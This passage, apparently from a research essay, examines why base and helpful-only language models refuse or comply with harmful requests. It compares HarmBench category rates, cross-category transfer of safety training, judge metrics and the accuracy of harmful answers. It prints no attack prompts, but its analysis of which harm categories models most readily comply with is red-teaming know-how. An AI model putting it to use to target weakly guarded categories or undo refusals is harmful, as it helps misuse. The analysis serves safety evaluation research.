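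Differences in ability or in the choice of requests don't easily explain the GuidedBench results, however. Those three base models have between 8 and 9 billion parameters and received the same 200 requests, yet one refused more than three times as often as another. Part of the gap may come from how well each model handles the prompt format, but most of it more likely comes from the pretraining text. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* cautiously suggests this explanation, noting that developers can now build safety into pretraining by filtering the data or adding safety-oriented examples. *Beyond Safe Data* supports it with base models trained for the purpose, which gave harmful responses less often when the researchers changed the pretraining text.

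Three changes in pretraining text could explain these refusals. Assistant transcripts on the web and synthetic text written by developers' own chat models both add examples of refusals. Safety filtering removes text that answers harmful requests, so on its own it should make a base model evade or ramble more, as well as refuse more. The fluent refusals of Qwen and Gemma look more like the result of added examples, although there is no direct evidence that Google added any to Gemma 2's pretraining text.

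### What still counts as a base model

Many of the comments on the 2024 post concern the filtered and synthetic text used to train newer base models. One reader suspected that Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 had also had some safety fine-tuning before release, but nothing in the developers' reports supports this. Another replied that filtering the data, or adding instruction data near the end of training, still leaves a model that predicts the next word on the internet. A third, who had raised the point about synthetic text, agreed that the developers had used only next-token prediction and objected only to the words "on the internet".

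This last version of the objection is the strongest. According to the same reader, the Qwen2 base models reliably follow two different dialogue layouts and score about as well on standard benchmarks as their instruction-tuned versions, which makes them very different from older base models such as GPT-2 and Pythia. Refusals from such a model could come indirectly from post-training, if an earlier chat model that its developer had trained to refuse wrote part of the base model's training text. Kissane and colleagues accepted the point and added it to the post's limitations. The objection applies even more strongly to the later result that Qwen 3.5 9B refused almost as often before post-training as after it.

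LLaMA 1 and Pythia are the best evidence against the objection. Meta collected all the web scrapes for LLaMA 1 before November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. The remaining sources, such as books and code, made up less than a tenth of the data and probably contained few refusals in ChatGPT's style. Pythia's training data, the Pile, is older still. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, and Pythia refused some even with the bare layout. The base version of Llama 2 7B, for which the post gives a cutoff of September 2022, also refused in the work by Qi and colleagues. The reader who had raised the point about synthetic data first guessed that safety filtering was the main cause of the refusals, then withdrew the comment because LLaMA 1 refused as well, but still thought it plausible that filtering and leaked ChatGPT text explain why newer base models refuse so fluently.

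The older models show that a base model can learn to refuse from text written almost entirely by people. They don't show that such text would produce a refusal rate near 97.5 percent. They also don't show that it would produce refusals that reflect an understanding of harm, since both models often refused by claiming incompetence. The evidence on what ordinary human writing teaches a model therefore comes from a handful of small models from before ChatGPT, and most of the recent figures can't be added to it.

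For someone deciding whether to release or use a particular base model, how often it refuses matters more than why it refuses. Two recent base models of similar size had refusal rates that differed by 68 percentage points on the same 200 requests.

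## Which categories of request show the failure most clearly

An overall refusal rate can hide large differences between kinds of request. A base model that refused half of a benchmark might refuse every question about weapons and answer every question about hacking, or the other way round. Published refusal counts for base models appear to cover only whole benchmarks, with no breakdown by category.

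The nearest evidence comes from helpful-only models, although their training to follow instructions turns out to affect the results a good deal.

### A model trained only to be helpful

Del Pinal and colleagues made their helpful-only model by fine-tuning the base version of Mistral 7B on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. They gave it 240 text requests from HarmBench's test set, excluding copyright requests. The model wrote five responses to each request, and Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic chat model, labelled 92.1 percent of the responses as harmful.

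Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) repeated the measurement in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*. They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on Alpaca, and they used the same judge and the same number of requests in each category. Their percentages suggest that they collected one response per request.

| Category | Requests | Harmful-response rate, five responses each | Largest likely standard error (points) | Harmful-response rate, second study |
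|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 42 | 97.6% | 2.4 | 100% |
| General harm | 18 | 95.6% | 4.9 | 94.4% |
| Illegal acts | 53 | 93.2% | 3.5 | 98.1% |
| Misinformation | 54 | 90.7% | 3.9 | 88.0% |
| Cybercrime | 52 | 89.2% | 4.3 | 96.2% |
| Harassment | 21 | 85.7% | 7.6 | 81.0% |
| All | 240 | 92.1% | 1.7 | 94.2% |

The 88.0 percent figure for misinformation is probably an error, because no whole number out of 54 gives that percentage. A count of 48, or 88.9 percent, would fit the overall rate.

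### How firm the order is

In the first study chemical and biological requests come out on top and cybercrime second from last, 8.4 points lower. The standard error of a difference between two rates is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The rates of 0.976 on 42 requests and 0.892 on 52 requests differ by 8.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.9 points. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 18 points, so the true difference could be zero.

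This calculation treats each request as a single yes-or-no result, although the model responded five times. The standard error would be 4.9 points if the five responses to a request always agreed, because the extra four would add no information, and about 2.2 points if they were unrelated. The true figure lies in between, and at the lower end the gap would clearly exceed sampling error. In the second study the gap was only 3.8 points, or two cybercrime requests out of 52, and cybercrime rose from fifth place to third.

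The differences among the six rates are also no larger than chance would typically produce. Treating each request as one observation, a chi-squared test of whether all six categories share one underlying rate gives 4.0, below the average of 5 expected if they do. Chemical and biological requests had the highest rate in both studies and harassment the lowest, which is some evidence that these two rankings aren't due to chance. But both studies drew on the same benchmark, so their agreement doesn't show whether other chemical requests would produce similar results.

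A model that answers almost everything is also poorly suited to ranking categories. Suppose, as an invented example, that a base model answers 60 percent of requests in one category and 30 percent in another, and that instruction tuning multiplies the odds of an answer by 50 in both. The rates become 98.7 and 95.5 percent. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to about 3, which is too small to detect with 50 requests per category. If tuning raised the odds more in one category than in the other, perhaps because the instruction data contained a lot of programming, even the order could change.

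The high overall rate does not indicate how base models respond. The Mistral model in *SafeEvo*, which may have been instruction-tuned, gave harmful responses to 42 percent of its HarmBench requests, less than half the rate of the helpful-only version. The Mistral 7B figures show that a model with instruction tuning and no safety training fails in every category, but not that it fails worse on chemical weapons than on cybercrime.

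### Two larger models with a different order

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn also published category rates for two larger models with very different histories, both of which they call "Helpful".

Researchers started with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, a base model. They had it answer 1,000 ordinary prompts, screened the prompts and answers to keep out anything about safety, and then trained 0.16 percent of its weights on the result. Because the model learned from its own answers, it probably stayed closer to its base version than Mistral 7B did when trained on Alpaca.

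The other model starts from Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411, which is already a chat model. The researchers trained it on 1,000 helpful examples, many of them about using software tools, but did nothing to remove the refusals its developer had trained into it. It is therefore not a helpful-only model in the usual sense, and its results can't substitute for a base model's.

| Category | Requests | Qwen 3.5 35B base, tuned to be helpful | Mistral-Large chat model, tuned further to be helpful |
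|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 65 | 24.6% | 72.3% |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 17.9% | 43.3% |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 0.0% | 26.8% |
| General harm | 22 | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| Illegal acts | 65 | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| All | 300 | 11.1% | 35.0% |

Misinformation requests have the highest rate here, followed by cybercrime, with chemical requests well behind. For Mistral-Large, the rate for misinformation is 29 points above the rate for cybercrime, a firm lead of about three and a half standard errors. The 16.5-point gap between cybercrime and chemical requests is less certain, at just under two standard errors.

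The zero for Qwen is less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge for this model, declined to score between 18 and 23 of the 300 responses from each Qwen model, and the rates exclude them. Most of the missing responses seem to be chemical. Two other models tuned from the same base have chemical rates of 2.5 and 2.7 percent, which are possible only if the judge scored responses to 40 and 37 of the 56 chemical requests. A judge may well decline to score a response because it is dangerous, so the missing responses may be the ones most likely to be harmful. If the judge skipped 16 chemical responses from the helpful model and all of them were harmful, the true rate would be 29 percent. That is still far below Mistral 7B's 97.6 percent, but it would put the rate for chemical requests above the rate for cybercrime.

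### Why the orders differ

Safety training probably explains most of the ranking of categories for Mistral-Large. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn trained two more versions of the model to decline harmful requests, each following a different written set of principles. In both versions, the failure rate fell from 26.8 to 3.6 percent for chemical requests, but only from 72.3 to 44.6 percent for misinformation. A chat model whose developer had already given it some safety training would probably show the same pattern.

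*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports how often attack prompts in several languages drew harmful responses from seven chat models. The average rates were 10.6 percent for misinformation, 9.7 percent for cybercrime and 6.7 percent for chemical and biological requests. No model had a higher rate for chemical and biological requests than for cybercrime, and every model had its lowest rate for harassment.

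Developers also differ in what they want their models to refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested chat models on 14 categories of harm and found that they declined about 95 percent of requests concerning violent crime but only 47 percent of those for specialised advice. The category declined least often varied from model to model. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request in five categories of unqualified advice that other models refused much less often, and attributes such differences to developers' policies. Two models built on Mistral 7B with little safety training fulfilled more than 90 percent of SORRY-Bench's requests, close to the rate that Del Pinal and colleagues found on HarmBench.

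Qwen's low rates probably come from pretraining, as *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* suggests for the refusals of the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B. They can't come from this kind of post-training, because the researchers started from the base model and screened safety material out of the tuning data. If pretraining is the source, how the categories rank in a recent base model depends partly on which refusals its developer included in the pretraining text.

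The tests also differed in ways that could affect individual rates. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn stopped Mistral 7B after 256 tokens, allowed Mistral-Large 1,024, and used a different judge for each of the three models. A short limit could lower the measured cybercrime rate, since an unfinished program may not count as usable. It can't have mattered much for Mistral 7B, whose cybercrime rate was 96.2 percent under that limit. None of these differences could plausibly explain why the chemical rate is near 100 percent in one model and near zero in another.

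The category a model complies with more often can change with the task. In the same study, the two larger models acted as an office assistant that could authorise harmful actions. Qwen had answered more cybercrime requests than chemical ones on HarmBench, but as the assistant it approved a shipment of precursors in 10.0 percent of 240 attempts and a request involving a former client's credentials in 0.8 percent. Mistral-Large approved them in 76.2 and 60.4 percent, respectively. Each rate comes from a single scenario and can't represent its category, but the results suggest that an order measured on written questions may not hold for other tasks.

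### What the category labels cover

HarmBench's chemical category, "Chemical & Biological Weapons/Drugs", also covers drugs, so a high rate there does not necessarily mean that the model helps with chemical weapons. Mazeika and colleagues use requests about making an illegal recreational drug to explain how they selected their prompts. Del Pinal and colleagues use a question about where to buy party drugs to show how their judge works in this category. That question may not be one of the 42 in their table, since the appendix that contains it describes 100 prompts per category, but it shows how broad the category is.

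The breadth of the category matters little for Mistral 7B, because only 5 of its 210 responses were safe. Even if just 20 of the 42 requests concerned weapons and all 5 safe responses were to those requests, the model would still have responded harmfully to weapons requests 95 percent of the time. The breadth matters a great deal for Mistral-Large, because its 15 harmful responses out of 56 (26.8 percent) could all have been about drugs.

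The cybercrime label covers writing malicious software, sending fraudulent messages, and breaking into computers and databases. Security staff do much the same things with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do, and textbooks explain how the attacks work. A short request rarely shows whether the person asking has permission.

Because security techniques have lawful uses, the internet is full of tutorials and forum threads that answer technical questions about them. A cybercrime request resembles these documents, so a base model is likely to continue it with an answer. A question about making a chemical weapon resembles fewer documents that answer it. On the mixture account, a base model should therefore answer cybercrime requests more readily, provided that its training text contains at least some refusals or evasions for the chemical ones. Mistral 7B doesn't test this prediction,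 because instruction tuning had already pushed both rates close to their maximum.

The judge's rules may also affect the categories unequally. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had instructions to label a response safe if it gave only general or educational information. A vague account of how an attack works would count as safe, and such accounts are common in writing about security. Some of the 28 cybercrime responses labeled safe, out of 260, may have answered the request with too little detail to be useful.

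The requests also vary in form. Of the 300 that the two larger models received, 100 came with a passage of background text. Mazeika and colleagues added these requests because anyone with a search engine could find answers to many of the plain ones, and they wanted some for which a model would give real additional help. A category with a larger share of these requests tests something different from one made up mostly of one-line questions, and a small model may lose track of a long passage before it either helps or refuses.

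### Requests with only harmful uses

One way to make categories comparable is to exclude requests that might have an innocent use. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) did this in *ClearHarm*, a set of 179 requests built for the research organisation FAR.AI. They call the requests "single-use" because the answers would be useful only for attacking someone.

Critics have two complaints about the older benchmarks. Many of the requests are ambiguous, such as those for medical advice or for arguments in favour of extreme political opinions, and a developer may reasonably want its model to answer them. Others are dual-use, meaning that a harmless question would get nearly the same information. In one example from the StrongREJECT benchmark, deleting a single word turns the harmful request into an ordinary programming question. A model that answers such requests may have failed to detect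 a bad purpose, but it hasn't released information that it should withhold from everyone.

To write the new set, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to propose kinds of request that a model should refuse. From its suggestions they chose biological, chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons, and malicious code, and had it write examples of each. They told it to avoid dual-use questions and to use the same mix of grammatical forms in every category, so that differences between categories wouldn't just reflect the wording. Hollinsworth and colleagues report from internal tests that many attacks that look very effective on older datasets are much less useful for extracting material in these categories.

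ClearHarm reduces ambiguity about which requests are harmful, but its categories are too small for precise comparisons. With equal shares, each of the five categories would have about 36 requests. If a model's true rate were near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference between two categories would be about 12 points, and only a gap of more than 23 points could be distinguished from chance. One chat model also wrote all the requests, so the set reflects what that model treats as clearly harmful. Malicious code is still the hardest category to label, because researchers who build defences sometimes use working samples.

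The distinction between single-use and dual-use requests could still help explain why base models answer harmful requests. If they answer mainly because the requests look like ordinary technical questions, they should answer single-use requests less often than dual-use ones, and the difference in answer rates between chemical and cybercrime requests should shrink when both are single-use. If they continue whatever text they are given, the distinction should make little difference. Running ClearHarm and a matched set of dual-use requests on an untuned base model would distinguish between these explanations.

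### What training on one category does to the others

Another kind of evidence comes from training a model to refuse requests in one category and then testing it on the others. The refusals should carry over fully if models treat all harmful requests as one kind of thing, and not at all if they treat each category as separate.

Del Pinal and colleagues tested their harassment-only and illegal-acts-only models in this way, alongside models whose 500 safety examples covered a broad range of harms. They trained each kind of model once under each of four written sets of principles, three based on ethical theories and one on obedience to people. The table shows the harmful-response rate averaged over the four sets.

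| Category tested | No safety training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only | Broad range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 98% | 39% | 9% | 10% |
| Cybercrime | 89% | 32% | 15% | 12% |
| Misinformation | 91% | 27% | 20% | 9% |
| Illegal acts | 93% | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| General harm | 96% | 9% | 8% | 3% |
| Harassment | 86% | 6% | 10% | 4% |

Training on harassment alone left the chemical rate between 32 and 44 percent, depending on the principles. Training on illegal acts alone left it between 5 and 14 percent, about as low as after training on everything. Even where the two came closest, the difference was 23 points, or nearly three standard errors. With 42 requests, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the order of the original rates could be.

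The harassment result is cleaner evidence of transfer than the illegal-acts result. Claude and Gemini checked each of the 700 candidate training prompts for chemical or biological content, and the researchers removed the two that either model had flagged. The model therefore learned to decline more than half of the chemical requests it had previously answered without seeing any refusals on that subject. The candidates about illegal acts were checked only for misinformation, so they may have included questions about drugs, which count as chemical in HarmBench. Direct practice could explain part of the low rate of 5 to 14 percent on chemical requests, so that rate may not measure transfer alone. Misinformation is a cleaner test of the illegal-acts training, and the rate there fell from 91 percent to between 13 and 29 percent.

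Training on harassment has a large but partial effect on other categories, and the effect weakens as requests look less like those in training. After harassment training, the model did best on harassment itself and on general harm, then on illegal acts, and worst on cybercrime and chemical requests. The chemical rate fell from near 98 percent, but not to the roughly 10 percent reached with broad training. This means the model doesn't rely only on one general notion of harm, nor does it treat the categories as entirely separate. One reason for the uneven effect may be the form of the requests. People who ask for help with harassment often want a way to hurt or embarrass someone they know, whereas people who ask about crime, hacking and chemistry usually want technical instructions.

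*SORRY-Bench* looks for links between categories by checking whether models that do well in one also do well in another. Such a correlation is weaker evidence, because a developer that works hard on safety will usually improve its model in every category at once. Del Pinal and colleagues changed only the subject of the training examples, keeping the model and the number of examples fixed, so a change in the chemical rate must come from the subject.

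The column for illegal acts suggests why the categories tend to fall in the order they do in chat models. Before safety training, the six rates were all high and close together. Afterward, misinformation and cybercrime stood out as the highest, as they did in Mistral-Large, the tuned Qwen model and the panel of seven chat models. Refusals learned from plainly criminal requests may extend more easily to requests about weapons and drugs than to requests that look like ordinary writing or programming.

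The same could hold for refusals that a base model picks up from its training text. Web pages probably contain many more refusals to help with everyday crime than with chemical weapons, but a base model could still apply them to chemical requests. It would then refuse chemical requests more often than requests for misinformation or code. Five hundred fine-tuning examples are very different from pretraining, though, and the Qwen results that seem to support this prediction are missing many of the chemical responses needed to test it.

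## How accurate the harmful answers are

HarmBench counts wrong answers too, so the rates for Mistral 7B and Qwen don't show how accurate their answers were. A model can comply with nearly every request and still get most of the chemistry wrong.

### Why a base model invents details

Technical instructions have a recognisable form, with numbered steps, exact quantities and product names. A model learns this form well because it appears in a great many training documents, but a particular quantity may appear in only one, or in none. The model must still predict something where the quantity belongs. It gives most of the probability to numbers of roughly the right size, then writes one of them. It gives little probability to an admission of ignorance, because people who don't know a figure rarely start a sentence that needs one. Kalai and Vempala (2023) make a similar point in *Calibrated Language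 Models Must Hallucinate* about text that breaks off to say the writer has no idea.

The paper's example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A good predictor should rate it as plausible, since people write many sentences like it, but almost any such sentence that a model made up would be false.

Models seem to make more errors about rare facts. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), models answer factual questions better when their pretraining text contains more related documents. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that don't exist and found that they behaved much as they did with rare real ones. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that common facts tend to crowd out rarer ones, so a false detail may be a true fact about something more familiar.

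### The theorem about facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala proved that a model of this kind must make errors about "arbitrary" facts, meaning facts that can't be worked out from any rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". Its main example is birthdays.

Suppose the training text contains N statements of people's birthdays. Einstein's appears repeatedly, while another person's appears once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of these statements that concern a person whose birthday appears exactly once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate how often the next statement would concern someone whose birthday hasn't appeared at all. If 20 percent of the statements are singletons, about 20 percent of new ones would concern such people.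 A base model asked about people in the same proportions can only guess in those cases, and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. It should therefore be wrong about 20 percent of the time, mostly about people whose birthdays it never saw.

With at least 99 percent probability, the error rate satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays E is 364, so the second term takes off about half a percentage point. With 100 million birthday statements, the third takes off another 1.5 points. A perfectly calibrated model with a singleton rate of 20 percent must then be wrong at least 18 percent of the time. With only a million statements the third term grows to 11.8 points and the guaranteed minimum drops to 7.7 percent, although the expected error stays near 20. Kalai and colleagues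 also show that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about the singleton rate, so the minimum can't be raised much.

The proof compares writing an answer with judging one. To turn a model into a judge, one accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/E and rejects it otherwise. On a test set that is half valid answers and half random errors, the judge's error rate, err_J, limits the writer's:

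err ≥ 2 · err_J − V/E − δ

Here V is the largest number of valid answers to any question. For a missing birthday, the best the model can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. This is below 1/364, so the judge rejects every date and is wrong about all the valid ones, which make up half of the test. With V equal to 2 (the true date and "I don't know"), the formula gives the writer an error rate of at least 99.5 percent. The actual rate for a blind guess is 99.7 percent.

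### When the theorem applies

The most important condition is calibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, if a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. The theorem requires only a weak version, in which the total probability the model gives to its more confident answers matches the share of those answers in the training distribution. If the total were too high, scaling those probabilities down together would reduce the training loss, and a flexible model should learn such a simple correction.

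Base models appear to be well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that even small base models were well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, but that one common kind of post-training undid this. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percent on average and calibration error by 13.1 percent. Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are inevitable only for base models. An assistant that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would predict text poorly.

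Calibration does little to help the reader of a dangerous answer. If a base model gives each of ten temperatures a 10 percent chance, its probabilities reflect its uncertainty, but the sentence it writes contains only one temperature and no warning that the others were equally likely.

The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no mistakes and that the questions come from the same distribution as the text. Real training text is full of mistakes and harmful requests are unusual questions, so actual error rates are probably higher. But the theorem only applies when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones, and according to *Innovation* (2026), one form of the 2023 version is uninformative once the training set is too large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it. The basic relationship held in the simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*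 (2025), where errors rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to about 6 percent of the training examples halved the errors in some cases, but made the models less well calibrated.

Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to be wrong about facts that appear several times in its training data or that follow from rules, such as arithmetic. Harmful requests about chemistry and programming involve both rule-based facts and arbitrary ones. Balancing a chemical equation follows rules, as does the grammar of a programming language. The conditions that one laboratory used and the name of an obscure software package are more like birthdays, which can't be worked out from rules. Neither paper gives a singleton rate (the share of facts that appear only once in the training data) for dangerous subjects, so the theorem predicts where a base model's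 answers will go wrong but not how often.

Small error rates add up in a long answer. For example, if a hypothetical procedure needs ten independent details and the model gets each right 90 percent of the time, all ten will be right in 35 percent of its answers. If it gets each right 80 percent of the time, the figure is 11 percent.

### Willing, convincing and correct

In *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) put harmful questions directly to the base version of LLaMA 2 7B. Its responses mostly stayed on the subject but said little about it. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4 gave them average scores of 3.93 for obeying the request, 3.75 for factual accuracy, 2.01 for depth and 2.18 for detail.

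The accuracy score can be misleading. A vague answer contains few claims that could be false, and a refusal may contain none, so a model can score well while giving little correct information. GPT-4 also graded the answers from its own knowledge, which may be wrong. The 240 questions covered eight kinds of harm, including malware and fraud, but had no chemical category.

Most judges don't attempt to measure quality at all. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, point out that a harmful answer requires a model that is both willing and able to give one, whereas many earlier judges checked only that it hadn't refused. Their StrongREJECT judge is a language model that notes whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

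score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

The researchers compared several automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses, taking the median of five ratings from 0 to 1 for each response. Searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.484 on average, StrongREJECT by 0.012, and HarmBench's judge by 0.013. The responses came from attacks on chat models, so the size of the error may differ for base models. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) lists responses that a judge can wrongly count as harmful, including some that only repeat the prompt and one that calls a bottle of water a bomb.

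However, a "convincing" answer can still be false. Under StrongREJECT's instructions, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints, the judge should mention any errors it notices, but no part of the score is for accuracy, and the judge should choose the higher rating when in doubt. The invented cases below illustrate the consequences.

| Response | Score from a phrase search | Ratings out of 5 (specific, convincing) | StrongREJECT score |
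|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | Any | 0 |
| Nonsense | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Vague answer | 1 | 2, 3 | 0.375 |
| Detailed answer with errors the judge misses | 1 | 5, 5 | 1 |
| Detailed and correct answer | 1 | 5, 5 | 1 |

StrongREJECT keeps nonsense from inflating a base model's apparent harmfulness, but it can still give full marks to hallucinated detail. Souly and colleagues limited this problem by choosing questions that anyone with internet access could answer well in under an hour. Few people could check an answer about a chemical weapon that easily, and none of the benchmark's six categories is for such weapons.

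According to a summary in *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) found that many responses that count as successful attacks contain hallucinated material that nobody could act on.

Models can also differ in how willing they are to answer harmful requests, independently of how much they know. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* tested four chat models from 2024 on questions about hazardous chemistry and on dangerous requests built from those questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75 percent of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the requests and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15 percent, but it answered only 45 percent of the questions correctly, a difference from o1 that compliance rates alone would not show.

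### Checking chemistry and checking code

A reader can't tell whether a chemical claim is correct just by reading it. Someone without training may not notice that a step is wrong until it fails. Even then, they may blame their own technique, because the result also depends on practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions.

Automatic scoring has a similar problem. *ChemLLM* (2024) warns that scores based on similarity to a reference answer can reward factually wrong chemistry written in the right style. Its benchmark instead uses 4,100 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer. *ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) tested 40 open models on questions at four levels of difficulty. Both benchmarks measure accuracy, so they don't show whether a model is less confident when it is wrong.

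The evidence on confidence comes from broader tests. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. The penalty was the squared gap between stated confidence and result, so a wrong answer received 0.81 at 90 percent confidence and 0.25 at 50 percent. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline of calibrated guessing. Calibration on short answers may also be a poor guide to calibration on long ones. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), which covers base models as well as assistants, treats calibration over several dependent steps of scientific reasoning as a separate question. A chemical procedure involves such steps, and a model's stated confidence shouldn't reassure anyone that the details are correct.

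Code is easier to check than chemistry because a computer can run it. The best-studied errors in code are invented software packages. A package is ready-made code that a program fetches from a public registry. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if the registry doesn't list it or first listed it after the model's training data ended. Checking this takes a single lookup, while chemistry has no comparable list of true statements.

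Models often refer to software packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) cites a 2024 test of 16 models by Spracklen and colleagues, in which an average of 5.2 percent of package references from commercial models and 21.7 percent from open ones were invented. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the average across eight models was 24.7 percent, and a small Qwen model reached 63.1 percent for the language Rust. These rates are for ordinary programming questions, not harmful requests.

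The inventions can be elaborate. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models by asking for help with a package that doesn't exist, and 16 answered as if it did. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, a worked example, a list of settings and a security tip. The model with the lowest rate of invention in the study, MiniMax-M3, attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft, which gives the reader less reason to look it up.

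When a model invents a package name, the installation usually fails and the user finds out at once, unless a criminal has registered a malicious package under that name. Models make this easier by inventing the same names repeatedly. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* found 104 names that all five of its models had invented. Code can also run without an error message and do the wrong thing. Still, a person who asks for a harmful program can usually learn from a failed run that something is wrong, so false details offer less protection against cybercrime than against chemical weapons.

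### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether imperfect answers help people in practice comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading chat models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, participants worked on five tasks that together served as a proxy for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks.

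Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent), a difference that is far from statistically significant. So few people finished in either group that the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit. It had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, which is close to significant. In a combined analysis of all the tasks, added afterwards, the researchers estimated that people with language models typically succeeded at 1.4 times the rate of the others, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

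Wrong details were part of the problem. The models could give step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when a task required choosing DNA fragments and reagents, they often suggested incorrect ones. The group with language models requested its first materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question, while an expert could catch the mistake and use the rest of the answer.

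None of this work tested base models or chemistry. A base model would probably have helped the participants less, because it is harder to question and often goes off topic. The models they used date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

### Does false detail make an answer safer?

False details make an answer less useful to someone who wants to cause harm. In chemistry, one wrong step can ruin a procedure, and the person may not know which step was wrong. If base models get obscure details wrong about as often as the theorem suggests, many of the answers counted in a harmful-response rate near 100 percent would not work. Treating them all as dangerous would overstate how much the model helps.

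Even a useless answer can injure someone who follows its false instructions for handling a hazardous substance, or the people nearby. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of regular users of language models, gives the example of a model that recommended sterilising frogs with ethanol, which sounds harmless but would have killed them. The same gaps in knowledge probably affect what a base model writes about protective equipment or first aid, so some of its mistakes will be dangerous.

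Evaluators who take confident but wrong detail at face value will overestimate what the model knows. If they find the errors, they may report that the model is harmless, even though it complied with every request. Reporting compliance and accuracy separately avoids both problems, but an expert then has to check dangerous claims against reliable sources, which creates a dangerous document.

The protection may also shrink as models improve. Ma and colleagues scored chat models for the harmfulness of their output, partly with StrongREJECT. In the Qwen 3.5 family, the score rose from 0.40 at 9 billion parameters to 0.66 at 27 billion, but was 0.63 at 122 billion. Across all the models tested, general ability correlated weakly with harmfulness (r = 0.35), and the correlation could have been due to chance. The scores reflect how specific and persuasive the answers were, so they can't show that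 the larger models were right more often.

The evidence on invented software packages is also mixed. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) concludes that newer models invent fewer of them, but its JavaScript counts don't clearly support this. Older models invented 21 of 606 package names, and newer models invented 21 of 325. Each name the newer models invented appeared only once, which makes those names harder for a criminal to exploit.

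The theorem suggests that a model's errors about facts repeated many times in its training text are failures to learn, so a larger or better-trained model should make fewer of them. A larger model trained on the same text will still have to guess at facts the text omits. Developers can remove dangerous facts deliberately, but otherwise the gaps depend on what people have published. A base model's mistakes about well-documented attack techniques and textbook chemistry are therefore a temporary obstacle at best.

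## Evidence from inside the models: recognising harm without refusing

A base model that answers a harmful request may or may not internally represent the request as harmful. Refusal rates can't distinguish these cases, because the model answers in both. The difference matters for post-training. If the model already distinguishes harmful requests from others, post-training would only have to connect that distinction to refusal. Otherwise, it would first have to teach the model what harm is. Researchers investigate this by measuring activity inside the network as it processes a request, and sometimes by changing that activity to see whether the response changes.

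### How to compute a refusal direction

While a model reads a prompt, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, or activation, for every token. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* averaged these activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtracted one average from the other:

r = μ − ν

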